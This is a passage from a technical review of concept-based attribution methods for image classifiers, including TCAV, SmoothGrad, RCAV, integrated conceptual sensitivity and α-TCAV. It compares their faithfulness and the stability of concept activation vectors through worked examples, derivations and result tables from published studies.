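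Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) obtained the most unfavourable result for SmoothGrad in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), ranks the pixels in every image by importance, replaces the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall sharply. Retraining matters because a network that has never seen images with missing pixels may fail just because the images look unfamiliar. With a random 90% of pixels removed, a ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with it.

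Hooker and colleagues used 15 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and trained five networks for each condition. The next table gives accuracy on photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food-101):

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food-101, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% | 37.24% | 68.13% |
| Vanilla gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% | 57.51% | 78.82% |
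| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% | 64.64% | 83.30% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.40% | 8.34% | 55.32% | 73.05% |

On unaltered images, the networks' accuracy was 66.65% and 84.54%. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest therefore lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and Hooker and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad was worse than a random ranking.

The last two columns suggest a different reading, that SmoothGrad may have placed informative pixels at both ends of its ranking. Such a ranking would fail a removal test based on signed values. Unless Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients, they ranked pixels by signed value, so the pixels left after removing the top 90% were those with the most negative slopes. A network trained on those pixels did almost as well as one trained on full images, and so did a network trained on the 10% with the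 most positive slopes.

Another possible explanation is that the missing pixels outline the object. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use their positions as a cue. Smoothness can also affect the result. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), blurring one attribution method's map improved its ROAR result enough to match two methods that had slightly outperformed it.

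Squaring each gradient before averaging gave a far better pixel ranking, but it removes the sign that TCAV needs, as taking absolute values does. The average of the squared attributions (v·g_i)² equals S̄² + s², where s is the spread across noisy copies. That average is never negative, so nearly every concept would get a TCAV score of 1.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not settled the question. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), cites comparisons on satellite images and climate data in which SmoothGrad often scored relatively well for faithfulness, including on ROAR. According to the review, however, such scores vary considerably with the model, the dataset and even the stage of training. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, such as deletion tests and checks of whether the attributions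 add up to the change in output from a baseline.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses noisy copies to certify that individual pixel attributions are robust, and measures faithfulness separately with a deletion test.

Other researchers make the network smoother, so that its vanilla gradient needs no averaging. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it, with a Gaussian filter inside the network. In Yeh and colleagues' earlier experiment on MNIST, adversarial training reduced the infidelity of the vanilla gradient from 2.42 to 0.36, while SmoothGrad on the ordinary network reduced it only to 1.88. Part of the reduction from adversarial training may occur because the retrained network's output changes less, which makes every prediction error smaller.

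The most relevant recent evidence for TCAV comes from *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which examined 116 hidden-layer features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. It compared each feature's attribution with the effect of steering, which means changing the feature's strength and running the model again. The attribution methods included integrated gradients and SHAP, which divides a prediction among features using game theory. In the study's linear setting, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect and −0.05 for its direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a non-linear setting, the correlation was 0.28 for size and again not significant for direction. These results matter for TCAV because its score uses only the direction, which the attributions failed to predict.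 However, the study used text tokens rather than images, so it may not apply to convolutional networks.

### From a pixel map to one concept

The weight test is easy to adapt to TCAV. The analyst keeps the CAV and the layers below the split fixed, randomises the upper network, and checks whether the concept attributions change. ROAR has no direct equivalent for TCAV, because a concept attribution is a single number per image and does not rank parts of the image.

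Infidelity can be adapted by considering only steps along the CAV. If a is the activation and t a random step length, the attribution S predicts a change of t·S, so the concept's infidelity is

E[ ( t·S − (h(a) − h(a − tv)) )² ]

Applied to S, max-sensitivity is the largest change in S between nearby images. Yeh and colleagues scaled every map to length 1 before measuring it, but S is a single number, so that scaling would leave only its sign. An analyst could instead divide by the average absolute value of S over the class.

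Their numerical results do not carry over. Smoothing could improve a pixel map on average while making v·g less accurate, because v·g depends only on the gradient's component along v. SmoothGrad also adds noise in every direction, whereas a test of the concept should change only the concept. Suppose the logit is a₁ − 3 · ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), the CAV points along a₁, and the activation is (0.9, 0). With noise of σ = 0.2 on a₁ alone, the smoothed attribution is +0.07. With the same noise on both a₁ and a₂, it is −0.09, so changes unrelated to the concept reverse its sign.

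### Robust CAV: taking a real step

A more direct approach is to add a fixed amount of the concept to the activation and see what happens to the output. Pfau and colleagues call their version Robust CAV (RCAV). With v of length 1 and a step of length α, the score for image x is

s(x) = h(f_l(x) + αv) − h(f_l(x))

Here h is the predicted probability of the class instead of its logit. The score for a whole class is the share of images with s(x) ≥ 0, minus 0.5, so a score of zero means the concept has no consistent effect.

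In the example, using h(a) itself as the output, the effect of a step from a = 0.9 depends on its length and direction:

| Step | New output | Change in output | Change per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 0.95 | +0.05 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 | 0.20 | −0.70 | −1.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | −0.50 | +1.0 |

So the vanilla slope has the right sign for the short step forward, and the smoothed slope for the long one. But the smoothed slope of −0.26 predicts a change of only −0.13 for the long step, because smoothing also averages over backward steps, where the slope is +1.

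A finite step is less prone to gradient instability because h is continuous. At a = 1.1, a step of 0.5 changes the output by −1.0, or −2.0 per unit. The per-unit change therefore differs by 0.6 between a = 0.9 and a = 1.1, while the vanilla slope differs by 3.0.

To test RCAV, Pfau and colleagues created two sets of images in which they could change the concept directly. They altered the contrast of the lymph-node images and added new textures to the clothes in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. In the training images, T-shirts had spirals and other garments had zigzags, dots or stripes. The researchers then blended one texture into another, for example by making a spiral T-shirt 10% zigzag, and recorded how the network's prediction changed.

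For each pair of images, they checked whether a method correctly identified the one whose prediction was more sensitive to the concept. Guessing gives 50%. On the clothing images, RCAV was right for 64% of pairs and TCAV for 53%. On the lymph-node images, the results varied by layer:

| Inception-v3 layer, from shallow to deep | TCAV | RCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 45% | 92% |
| Mixed 5c | 68% | 89% |
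| Mixed 6d | 69% | 83% |
| Mixed 7b | 70% | 91% |

The rank correlation of −0.09 that Pfau and colleagues reported for TCAV matches the result for the shallowest of these layers. In the other three, TCAV was clearly better than guessing. One would expect this pattern if gradients are less reliable in shallow layers. Pfau and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor approximation even for small changes.

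Their test of step length casts some doubt on that explanation. In the shallowest layer, the average change in probability was 0.00002 for a step of 0.1, 0.0002 for a step of 1 and 0.002 for a step of 10. The change was proportional to the step, as it would be if the gradient were constant along the step, although the gradient could still vary for individual images. Even the step of 0.1 ranked 81% of pairs correctly, compared with 45% for TCAV.

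Some of RCAV's advantage may come from its use of probabilities. With two classes, a small change in the difference between their logits changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 for an undecided network and 0.0099 for one that is 99% certain, so the same small logit change moves the undecided network's prediction about 25 times as far. RCAV's score and the measured effect of contrast both include this factor because both use probabilities. Pfau and colleagues describe TCAV's score as a cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradient. A fairer comparison would include the gradient of the probability, with its length, and a SmoothGrad version of it, neither of which they tested.

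RCAV also depends on a CAV that represents the concept well. If the CAV is poor, RCAV still accurately measures the effect of a real step along that direction, but not the effect of the concept. On the clothing images, RCAV worked in only two neighbouring layers. In four sampled layers, the best single direction captured only 24% to 44% of the change in activations that the new textures caused.

### Integrated conceptual sensitivity: adding up gradients along a path

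A gradient can also be misleadingly small when the network is already certain, a problem called saturation. Suppose the output is a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and the concept has raised a from 0 to 5. The probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.993, but its slope at a = 5 is only 0.0066. Multiplying that slope by the change in a gives 0.033, far less than the actual rise of 0.493. SmoothGrad with modest noise would not solve this problem, because the slope is small everywhere near a = 5.

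Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, address saturation with integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). They choose a baseline activation a′, such as that of a black or white image, and average the concept's slope along the straight line from a′ to the image's activation a:

ICS = [(a − a′)·v] × ∫₀¹ v·∇h(a′ + t(a − a′)) dt

The term in square brackets measures how much further the image lies along the concept direction than the baseline does. In the example, ICS is 0.493, which is the full rise in probability.

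One of their baselines removes a fixed amount λ of the concept, a′ = a − λv. The integral then reduces to a simple difference:

ICS = h(a) − h(a − λv)

ICS takes a finite step backward. For the function with the kink at a = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, ICS is 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5, while RCAV with α = 0.5 gives −0.7. The positive ICS value means that the concept already present has raised the output, which helps an analyst explain why the network predicted "zebra". The negative RCAV value means that more of the concept would lower the output, which is relevant if the analyst wants to know whether more stripes would help.

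Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on noisy images of horizontal or vertical bars, coloured red or green. They trained a small network to recognise orientation, and it reached 100% accuracy on test images. Colour was irrelevant to the label, yet the TCAV scores for colour were significant in two of the three layers. ICS was close to zero for colour and about +0.5 or −0.5 for orientation, depending on the direction of the bar.

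This comparison changed two things at once, since TCAV counted signs, while ICS averaged values and used a path integral. The raw concept attributions for colour were already smaller than those for orientation, so averaging them without a path integral might have fixed part of the problem.

The group also tested whether ICS helps people predict a network's behaviour. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Average accuracy was 69% without explanations, 65% with explanations of the class as a whole, and 82% when participants also saw ICS scores for each picture. For pictures that the network got wrong, which are often the ones an engineer most needs to understand, the improvement from 68% to 74% was not statistically significant.

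ICS requires choosing a baseline instead of σ. Every concept appears unimportant if λ is very small, and every direction seems to matter if it is very large. Schrouff and colleagues left the tuning of λ to future work and mentioned SmoothGrad only as a method others might combine with TCAV.

### Comparing the four methods

The values in this table are for h(a) = a − 3 · ReLU(a − 1) at a = 0.9. The gradient methods give slopes, and the others give total changes.

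| Method | Question | Value | Settings to choose | Passes per image | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | What would a tiny increase in the concept do? | +1 | None | 1 forward, 1 backward | Sign can flip between nearly identical images; slope vanishes under saturation |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | What would a tiny increase do, averaged over noisy versions? | −0.26 | σ, number of copies n, where to add noise | n forward, n backward | Sign can depend on σ; noise also changes things unrelated to the concept |
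| Finite step (RCAV), α = 0.5 | What would a set amount more of the concept do? | −0.7 | α, logit or probability | 1 forward, plus 1 through the upper network for each CAV | A long step may produce activations that no real image has |
| Path integral (ICS), λ = 0.5 | What has the concept contributed, compared with a baseline? | +0.5 | Baseline, number of points m on the path | m forward and m backward through the upper network, or 1 extra forward pass for each CAV if the baseline only removes the concept | Result depends on the baseline |

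A finite step takes much less computation than SmoothGrad for a single concept, but not for a significance test with 500 CAVs. For 1,000 zebra pictures, the finite step needs 500,000 extra forward passes through the upper network, whereas SmoothGrad needs 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes in total because it can use the same gradients for every CAV. A path integral from a black image can also reuse its gradients, since its path does not depend on the CAV.

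## How much instability comes from the concept vector and the scoring rule?

SmoothGrad stabilizes only the gradient. A concept attribution also changes when the analyst retrains the CAV on different images, and TCAV magnifies small changes in either the gradient or the CAV because it counts positive signs. For some layers and images, the CAV is probably the larger source of instability.

### Three parts of a change

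If the CAV changes by Δv and the gradient by Δg, the attribution goes from v·g to (v + Δv)·(g + Δg). Multiplying out gives

Δ(v·g) = v·Δg + Δv·g + Δv·Δg

The first term is the effect of the gradient alone, the second is the effect of the CAV alone, and the third appears only when both change. Image B from the first example had v = (0.6, 0.8), g = (0.15, −0.10) and an attribution of +0.010. Suppose retraining turns v to (0.50, 0.87) and a slight change to the picture lowers the first slope to 0.13:

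| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v·Δg | 0.6 × (−0.02) | −0.012 |
| Δv·g | (−0.10 × 0.15) + (0.07 × −0.10) | −0.022 |
| Δv·Δg | (−0.10) × (−0.02) | +0.002 |

The attribution ends at −0.022. The third term is negligible here because the CAV and the gradient both change only slightly, but it matters when the CAV turns by tens of degrees and the gradient changes by a large fraction of its length.

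If the two changes are independent and each averages zero, the three terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. SmoothGrad reduces Δg, which reduces the first and third terms. The second term remains, with the average gradient ḡ in place of g.

### More random pictures make a steadier CAV

Wenkmann and Garreau (ICML 2026) keep the concept pictures fixed and increase the number of random pictures, N. This matches common practice, since labelled concept pictures are scarce (about 50 per concept in BRODEN) and random ones are easy to get. They measure the CAV's variability by adding up the variances of its entries.

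The simplest CAV is the difference between the mean concept activation and the mean random activation. The concept mean is fixed, and the mean of N independent random activations has 1/N times the variance of a single one, so the CAV's variance is exactly proportional to 1/N. For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the CAV's error approaches a normal distribution with covariance Σ/N, where Σ describes how the error varies in each entry of the CAV and how the entries' errors are correlated. The proof assumes that the CAV converges to a single vector as N grows, and that the random activations surround the mean concept activation on all sides.

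The attribution is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, with the gradient as the weights, so

variance of S = gᵀΣg / N

Doubling N halves this variance, and doubling the gradient quadruples it.

The 1/N rule covers only the variance from the random pictures. Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept pictures as a random sample too, which adds a second term that more random pictures cannot reduce. If concept and random activations vary equally, the variance of the difference-of-means vector is proportional to 1/N + 1/50 with 50 concept pictures. Going from 50 to 500 random pictures then lowers that sum from 0.040 to 0.022, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.020.

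### The measurements

Wenkmann and Garreau tested values of N from 10 to 300. At each value they trained 50 CAVs on separately drawn random examples, measured how much the CAVs varied, and repeated this ten times. They tested the image models ResNet50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". They also tested a small network that predicts income from census data, two language models, and two models that combine images with text, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. They report that CAV variance fell roughly as 1/N throughout, while the variance of the TCAV score stayed about constant in most settings.

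The curves fitted to the ResNet50 results are less uniform. Each has the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that remains however many random pictures are used. The next table shows how much of the variance at N = 10 is left at N = 300, calculated from these curves. A pure 1/N decline would leave 3%.

| Classifier | CAV, layer2 | TCAV score, layer2 | CAV, layer3 | TCAV score, layer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
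| Difference of means | 5% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Logistic regression | 14% | 28% | 13% | 10% |
| Linear support vector machine | 63% | 66% | 73% | 53% |

Using thirty times as many random pictures barely helps the support vector machine, TCAV's original default. Wenkmann and Garreau note that some settings converge slowly, as one would expect from a theory about very large N. Another possible explanation is that training adds noise by visiting the examples in random order.

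The table also suggests that the score's variance levels off mainly where the CAV's does. With difference of means, both variances fall by at least 90%. These figures come from fitted curves rather than raw measurements, but they make it doubtful that the scoring rule alone causes the plateau in ResNet50.

The size of the plateau varies widely. For logistic regression in layer2 of ResNet50, the plateau corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.04 in the TCAV score, which would rarely change a conclusion. For a support vector machine trained on the concept "male" in one layer of the census network, it corresponds to 0.31, so the score could be 0.8 in one run and 0.2 in the next.

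### Why a score can keep changing

Wenkmann and Garreau explain the plateau by borderline examples, whose attributions are close to zero. Let S∞ be the attribution that an image would get from the limiting CAV. With N random pictures, the chance that a retrained CAV gives the opposite sign is about

Φ( −√N · |S∞| / √(gᵀΣg) )

where Φ is the same normal probability function as before. If gᵀΣg = 1, the chances are:

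| S∞ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 44% | 31% | 19% | below 0.1% |
| 0.005 | 49% | 48% | 47% | 31% |

An image with S∞ = 0 would get a positive attribution half the time at any N.

These flips do not average out over a class, because every image uses the same CAV. Suppose 50 of 500 zebra images are borderline. If their signs flipped independently, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.007. If their gradients point in nearly the same direction, a new CAV flips all 50 together, and the standard deviation is 0.05.

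Wenkmann and Garreau offer this as an intuition, without proof. The variance could plateau indefinitely only if some images had a nonzero gradient but an attribution of exactly zero under the limiting CAV, which would be a coincidence in a trained network. (An image with a zero gradient has S = 0 for every CAV, so it never flips.) With enough random pictures, the variance should therefore start falling again. This is of little help to an analyst with a few hundred pictures, as the last row of the table shows.

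### Does SmoothGrad reduce these flips?

SmoothGrad tends to shrink gradients, and a smaller gradient lowers gᵀΣg/N, the variance that retraining causes. That does not make the sign any safer. If the gradient becomes cg, with c greater than zero, then

v·(cg) = c(v·g)

for every possible CAV v. Each retrained CAV gives the same sign as before, so the chance of a flip is unchanged. In the formula above, c multiplies both |S∞| and √(gᵀΣg) and cancels. SmoothGrad can therefore only affect CAV-induced flips by changing the gradient's direction.

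That change can make matters worse. In the earlier example with a kink, nearly identical images had gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −2). Suppose that retraining adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each entry of v = (0.6, 0.8), and that half of SmoothGrad's noisy copies land on each side of the kink:

| Gradient | S | Standard deviation of S | Chance that retraining flips the sign |
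|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.14 | practically 0 |
| (1, −2) | −1.0 | 0.22 | practically 0 |
| Average, (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.11 | 3.7% |
| Average shrunk by half, (0.5, −0.25) | 0.1 | 0.056 | 3.7% |

Each vanilla attribution keeps its sign when the CAV is retrained but changes sign when the image crosses the kink. SmoothGrad removes the jump at the kink, but its averaging brings the attribution so close to zero that retraining the CAV can reverse its sign.

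Smoothing helps when the gradient fluctuates at right angles to v. Suppose the gradient alternates between (0.92, −0.44) and (−0.68, 0.76). The attribution is 0.2 in both cases, and retraining v would flip its sign 2.5% of the time. Averaging the two gradients gives (0.12, 0.16), which points along v. The attribution is still 0.2, but its standard deviation across retrainings falls from 0.10 to 0.02, so a sign flip becomes practically impossible.

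It is unclear which case is more common in real networks. Wenkmann and Garreau used only vanilla gradients, as did Schnoor and colleagues. Mikriukov and colleagues did not report how SmoothGrad changed the angle between v and g.

### Replacing the yes-or-no count

Schnoor and colleagues change the scoring rule instead. Where standard TCAV counts each image as 1 or 0, their α-TCAV gives it a vote between 0 and 1,

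vote = Φ(αS)

and averages the votes over the class. The setting α controls how sharply the vote rises around zero. A very large α reproduces the standard count, and a very small one turns every vote into 0.5.

A single α is rarely right for a whole class, because the noise in S depends on the image's gradient. For class scores, they therefore divide each attribution by its own standard deviation:

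score = (1/m) · Σ Φ(κ · S_i / τ_i), with τ_i² = g_iᵀ Cov(v) g_i

Here m is the number of images, Cov(v) is the covariance of the CAV (Σ/N in the earlier notation), and κ is a sharpness setting that is the same for every image. For a difference-of-means CAV, τ_i is easy to estimate without the full covariance matrix. The analyst takes the dot product of g_i with each random activation and each concept activation, divides the variance within each group by the group's size, and adds the two results.

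Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ. With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the image's true attribution is positive, given the observed one and no prior opinion. The true attribution is the one computed with the average CAV over all possible samples of pictures. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the vote has the same mean as the standard vote averaged over s CAVs, each trained on its own share of the pictures.

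The five zebras show the effect. As before, each entry of v has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Image | S | τ | Standard vote | Vote, κ = 1 | Vote, κ = 0.5 (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| E | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Score | | | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

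Lowering image B's first slope from 0.15 to 0.13 moved the standard score from 0.60 to 0.40. With κ = 1, the same change moved the score from 0.57 to 0.51.

### One large sample or several small ones?

The two groups give conflicting advice about how to spend a fixed number of pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau make two recommendations:

- For a stable CAV, for example to steer a network along the concept direction, use difference of means and as many random pictures as possible. They cite a measurement that this method is about 46 times faster than logistic regression.
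- For a stable TCAV score, split the random pictures into several modest sets, train a CAV on each, and average the scores. The variance then falls in proportion to the number of sets. In their experiments, doubling the number of sets took about 1.5 times as long.

Schnoor and colleagues advise against splitting the pictures, arguing that a CAV trained on a fifth of them is noisier, which pulls the average vote towards 0.5. They recommend training one CAV on all the pictures and using smooth votes.

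The next table uses these formulas to compare the options for single images, assuming the same total number of pictures for each option. The neutral image has a true attribution of zero, and the clear image has a true attribution two standard deviations above zero when a single CAV uses all the pictures.

| Method | Neutral image, mean vote | Standard deviation | Clear image, mean vote | Standard deviation |
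|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, standard vote | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Five CAVs, averaged standard votes | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| One CAV, smooth vote, κ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| One CAV, smooth vote, κ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Splitting makes the neutral image's vote much less noisy, but it makes the clear image's vote noisier and less decisive. Whether it helps a class score therefore depends on how many images are borderline. The smooth vote with κ = 0.5 has the same mean as the five-way split and a lower standard deviation in both columns. For a neutral image, its variance is about a third lower. Schnoor and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than the split's, for single images and for whole classes, if the CAV noise is Gaussian with known covariance. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the covariance.

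They tested the method on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs labelled with attributes. They kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, trained a small non-linear classifier on its output, and examined ten attributes and ten species. They drew 250 sets of pictures at each of three total sizes, 40, 160 and 400, and compared the scores. Scores from standard TCAV varied most, and those from the smooth vote matched to a five-way split varied least. The ranking of concepts hardly changed between matched methods, so an analyst who only wants to know which concepts matter most would gain little.

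The score's variance fell as the number of pictures, N, grew for every method, including standard TCAV, though generally more slowly than 1/N. Wenkmann and Garreau report a plateau for most of their settings, but their difference-of-means curves for ResNet50 agree with this result. Schnoor and colleagues also used difference-of-means CAVs.

To check the votes of individual images, they trained a reference CAV on a large separate set and compared each vote with the reference's sign. κ = 1 did best overall when the reference pooled all species, but the more cautious setting was generally better when the reference compared birds with and without the attribute within each species. Both tests measure agreement with another CAV, so they do not show that the votes are faithful. The experiment also provides little evidence about shallow layers, because only the small classifier lay above the CAV's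 layer.

### Smoothing the score or smoothing the gradient

SmoothGrad changes S before TCAV takes its sign, while α-TCAV leaves S unchanged and reduces the weight of attributions that are small compared with the CAV's noise. Unlike SmoothGrad, α-TCAV requires no extra backward passes.

α-TCAV softens a gradient-induced flip only if the attribution is close to zero on both sides, as with image B. It does not help with the images on either side of the kink, whose attributions were +1.4 and −1.0. With the same CAV noise as before, these are 9.9 and 4.5 standard deviations from zero, so their votes are practically 1 and 0. The standard deviation τ covers uncertainty about the CAV but not about the gradient, so α-TCAV can give confident and opposite answers for two pictures that look the same.

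An analyst could combine the methods by using the smoothed attribution S̄ = v·ḡ and calculating τ from ḡ. The sampling error of SmoothGrad could go into the same formula:

τ² = ḡᵀ Cov(v) ḡ + s²/n

Here s is the standard deviation of the attribution across the n noisy copies. This would give less weight to attributions whose sign depends on the noise draw. It would not show whether the noise level σ was a sensible choice. Neither group has tested such a combination.

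Each attribution is divided by its own τ, so the votes do not change if SmoothGrad only shrinks the gradients. With a single fixed α, halving every attribution would move every vote towards 0.5.

### Fifteen retrainings

Mikriukov and colleagues measured CAV stability separately from their SmoothGrad experiment. They trained each CAV 15 times from different starting conditions, with 80 pictures per concept for training and 20 for testing, and calculated the average cosine similarity between the results. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The group did this for six networks:

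| Network and layer | 1D-CAV | 3D-CAV |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, layer 1 (shallowest) | 0.977 | 0.346 |
| YOLOv5s, layer 4 | 0.971 | 0.553 |
| YOLOv5s, layer 7 | 0.859 | 0.664 |
| YOLOv5s, layer 10 (deepest) | 0.929 | 0.602 |
| ResNet50, layer 1 | 0.969 | 0.726 |
| ResNet50, layer 4 | 0.919 | 0.749 |
| ResNet50, layer 7 | 0.869 | 0.648 |

In the shallowest YOLOv5s layer, two retrainings of a 1D-CAV typically differ in direction by about 12 degrees, and two retrainings of a 3D-CAV by about 70 degrees. Retrained 3D-CAVs had similarly low cosine similarity in the shallowest layers of the other two detectors, Faster R-CNN (0.271) and SSD (0.244). In the three classifiers, the corresponding similarities were between 0.73 and 0.79.

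The group suggests that 3D-CAVs vary because they have many entries and few training pictures. A more specific explanation is that gradient descent changes a linear classifier's weights only along combinations of the training activations. With 240 pictures and many thousands of weights, the weights would keep their random starting values in most directions unless a penalty on large weights removed them. A 1D-CAV has few enough entries for the pictures to determine most or all of them. This explanation fits Wenkmann and Garreau's finding that the starting values hardly mattered in their small census network, but nobody has tested it on the detectors.

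A CAV can have a high cosine and still separate concepts poorly. In ResNet50's deepest layer, 2D-CAVs had a cosine of 0.976 but an F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.423. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore multiply the cosine by the F1 score to get a single stability value. In YOLOv5s's shallowest layer, this value was 0.732 for 1D-CAVs and 0.199 for 3D-CAVs. They found that stability improved with more concept pictures, and they recommend at least 40 to 60 per concept.

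In ResNet50, the 1D-CAVs became less consistent in layers closer to the output, while the gradient became more stable. In the deepest layer, SmoothGrad changed attributions by less than 1%, so most of the remaining instability there must come from the CAV. SmoothGrad would be of little use in such a layer, but training the CAV on more images might help.

The cosine of 0.346 and the CAD of about 27% for the same layer cannot show whether the CAV is the bigger problem, because they measure different things. CAD compares two gradients using the same CAV, so it excludes retraining noise, while the cosine compares two CAVs without using a gradient. Putting them on the same scale would require keeping the gradient fixed and calculating how much v·g changes from one retrained CAV to the next.

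That change can be small even if the CAV changes direction a lot. Suppose each retrained CAV consists of a stable part of length 1 plus independent noise with total variance T. In high dimensions, the cosine between two retrainings is then about 1/(1 + T), so a cosine of 0.346 gives T = 1.89 and a cosine of 0.977 gives T = 0.024. But only the noise along the gradient affects the attribution. If the noise is spread evenly over the 100,352 entries of a 3D-CAV in the example layer from the first section, its standard deviation along the gradient is √(1.89/100,352) = 0.0043. For a 1D-CAV with 512 entries, it is √(0.024/512) = 0.0068. The 3D-CAV's attributions would therefore be slightly steadier, even though its direction changes much more, if the gradient had the same length and the same angle to the stable part in both cases.

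This means the advantage of 1D-CAVs in the table may not carry over to attributions. It is not a reason to prefer 3D-CAVs, because real noise is not spread evenly and averaging over positions changes both the length and the angle of the gradient.

### Errors that remain when v and g are both stable

A CAV can be the same in every retraining and still point in the wrong direction. Suppose an activation has two components, a₁ and a₂. The concept raises only a₁, but an unrelated signal, such as overall brightness, adds an equal amount to both, and that amount varies between pictures. The best linear classifier subtracts a₂ from a₁ to cancel the brightness, so its CAV points along (1, −1). Adding the concept to a picture moves the activation along (1, 0). If the gradient is (1, 2), the CAV gives an attribution of (1 − 2)/√2 ≈ −0.71, while the concept's actual direction gives +1. Neither more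 random pictures nor SmoothGrad would correct the sign.

Pahde and colleagues (2025) address this problem with pattern-based CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau describe such a CAV as the direction that best follows the strength of the concept, rather than the one that best separates two sets of pictures. According to Schnoor and colleagues, this vector is the difference of means. In the example, it is (1, 0) if both sets of pictures are equally bright on average. Difference of means, which gave the steadiest CAVs for ResNet50, therefore also avoids the distortion in that case. If the concept pictures are brighter on average, the CAV also includes brightness.

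In *Adversarial TCAV* (2020), Soni and colleagues add small adversarial changes to the concept pictures before training the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau report that this makes the vectors more stable. A second version also makes the directions for concept and non-concept pictures more distinct.

*Explaining Explainability* found three further problems, which Wenkmann and Garreau summarise. The same concept can give inconsistent directions in different layers. CAVs for related concepts overlap, so a positive attribution for one may partly reflect another. A CAV can also depend on where the concept appeared in the training images. Averaging over positions, as a 1D-CAV does, should reduce this dependence but does not reduce the overlap between concepts.

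*GCAV* (2025) addresses the first problem by aligning the CAVs from different layers and merging them into one global vector. This may make results easier to compare across layers, but it changes only v, so the network's gradients remain as unstable as before. Differences between layers can also be real, since a network may encode stripes in an early layer but use them for "zebra" only in a later one.

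The choice of pictures can matter as much as their number. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity if they come from different datasets. In the bird experiment, the reference that pooled all species and the one that compared birds within each species often gave considerably different counts of pictures with positive attributions. If an attribute is common in only a few species, its pooled CAV partly describes those species. More pictures from the same pool would make that CAV more stable, but it would still partly describe those species.

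## What should a stability analysis compare?

A concept attribution depends on the image, the CAV, the layer and the method for computing the gradient. A stability analysis should change one of these at a time, so the analyst can tell which one changed the attribution. It should also check the attribution against the network's behaviour, because a stable attribution can still be wrong. Mikriukov and colleagues varied the gradient method but did not alter the images, so their experiment lacks the most direct test of gradient instability.

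Researchers have not settled on a standard test of stability. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports finding no standard measure of explanation stability for concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts and then use it to choose a class. It measures the overlap between the concepts that are active for a clean picture and those active for a corrupted version. For other kinds of attribution, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) modified that measure in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) compares repeated runs of methods that involve randomness.

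### Nine comparisons

The last column of the table lists published work that made the same or a similar comparison. "Proposal" marks the parts that follow from the arguments in the previous sections but have no published precedent there.

| Comparison | Stays the same | Changes | Measure | What the result can show | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Picture, CAV, layer | Vanilla gradient or SmoothGrad | Sign agreement, CAD | How much the choice of estimator matters | Mikriukov and colleagues |
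| Noise draw | Picture, CAV, layer, σ, n | SmoothGrad's random noise | Spread of the smoothed attribution | Whether n is large enough | *REVEL*, for other methods; proposal for CAVs |
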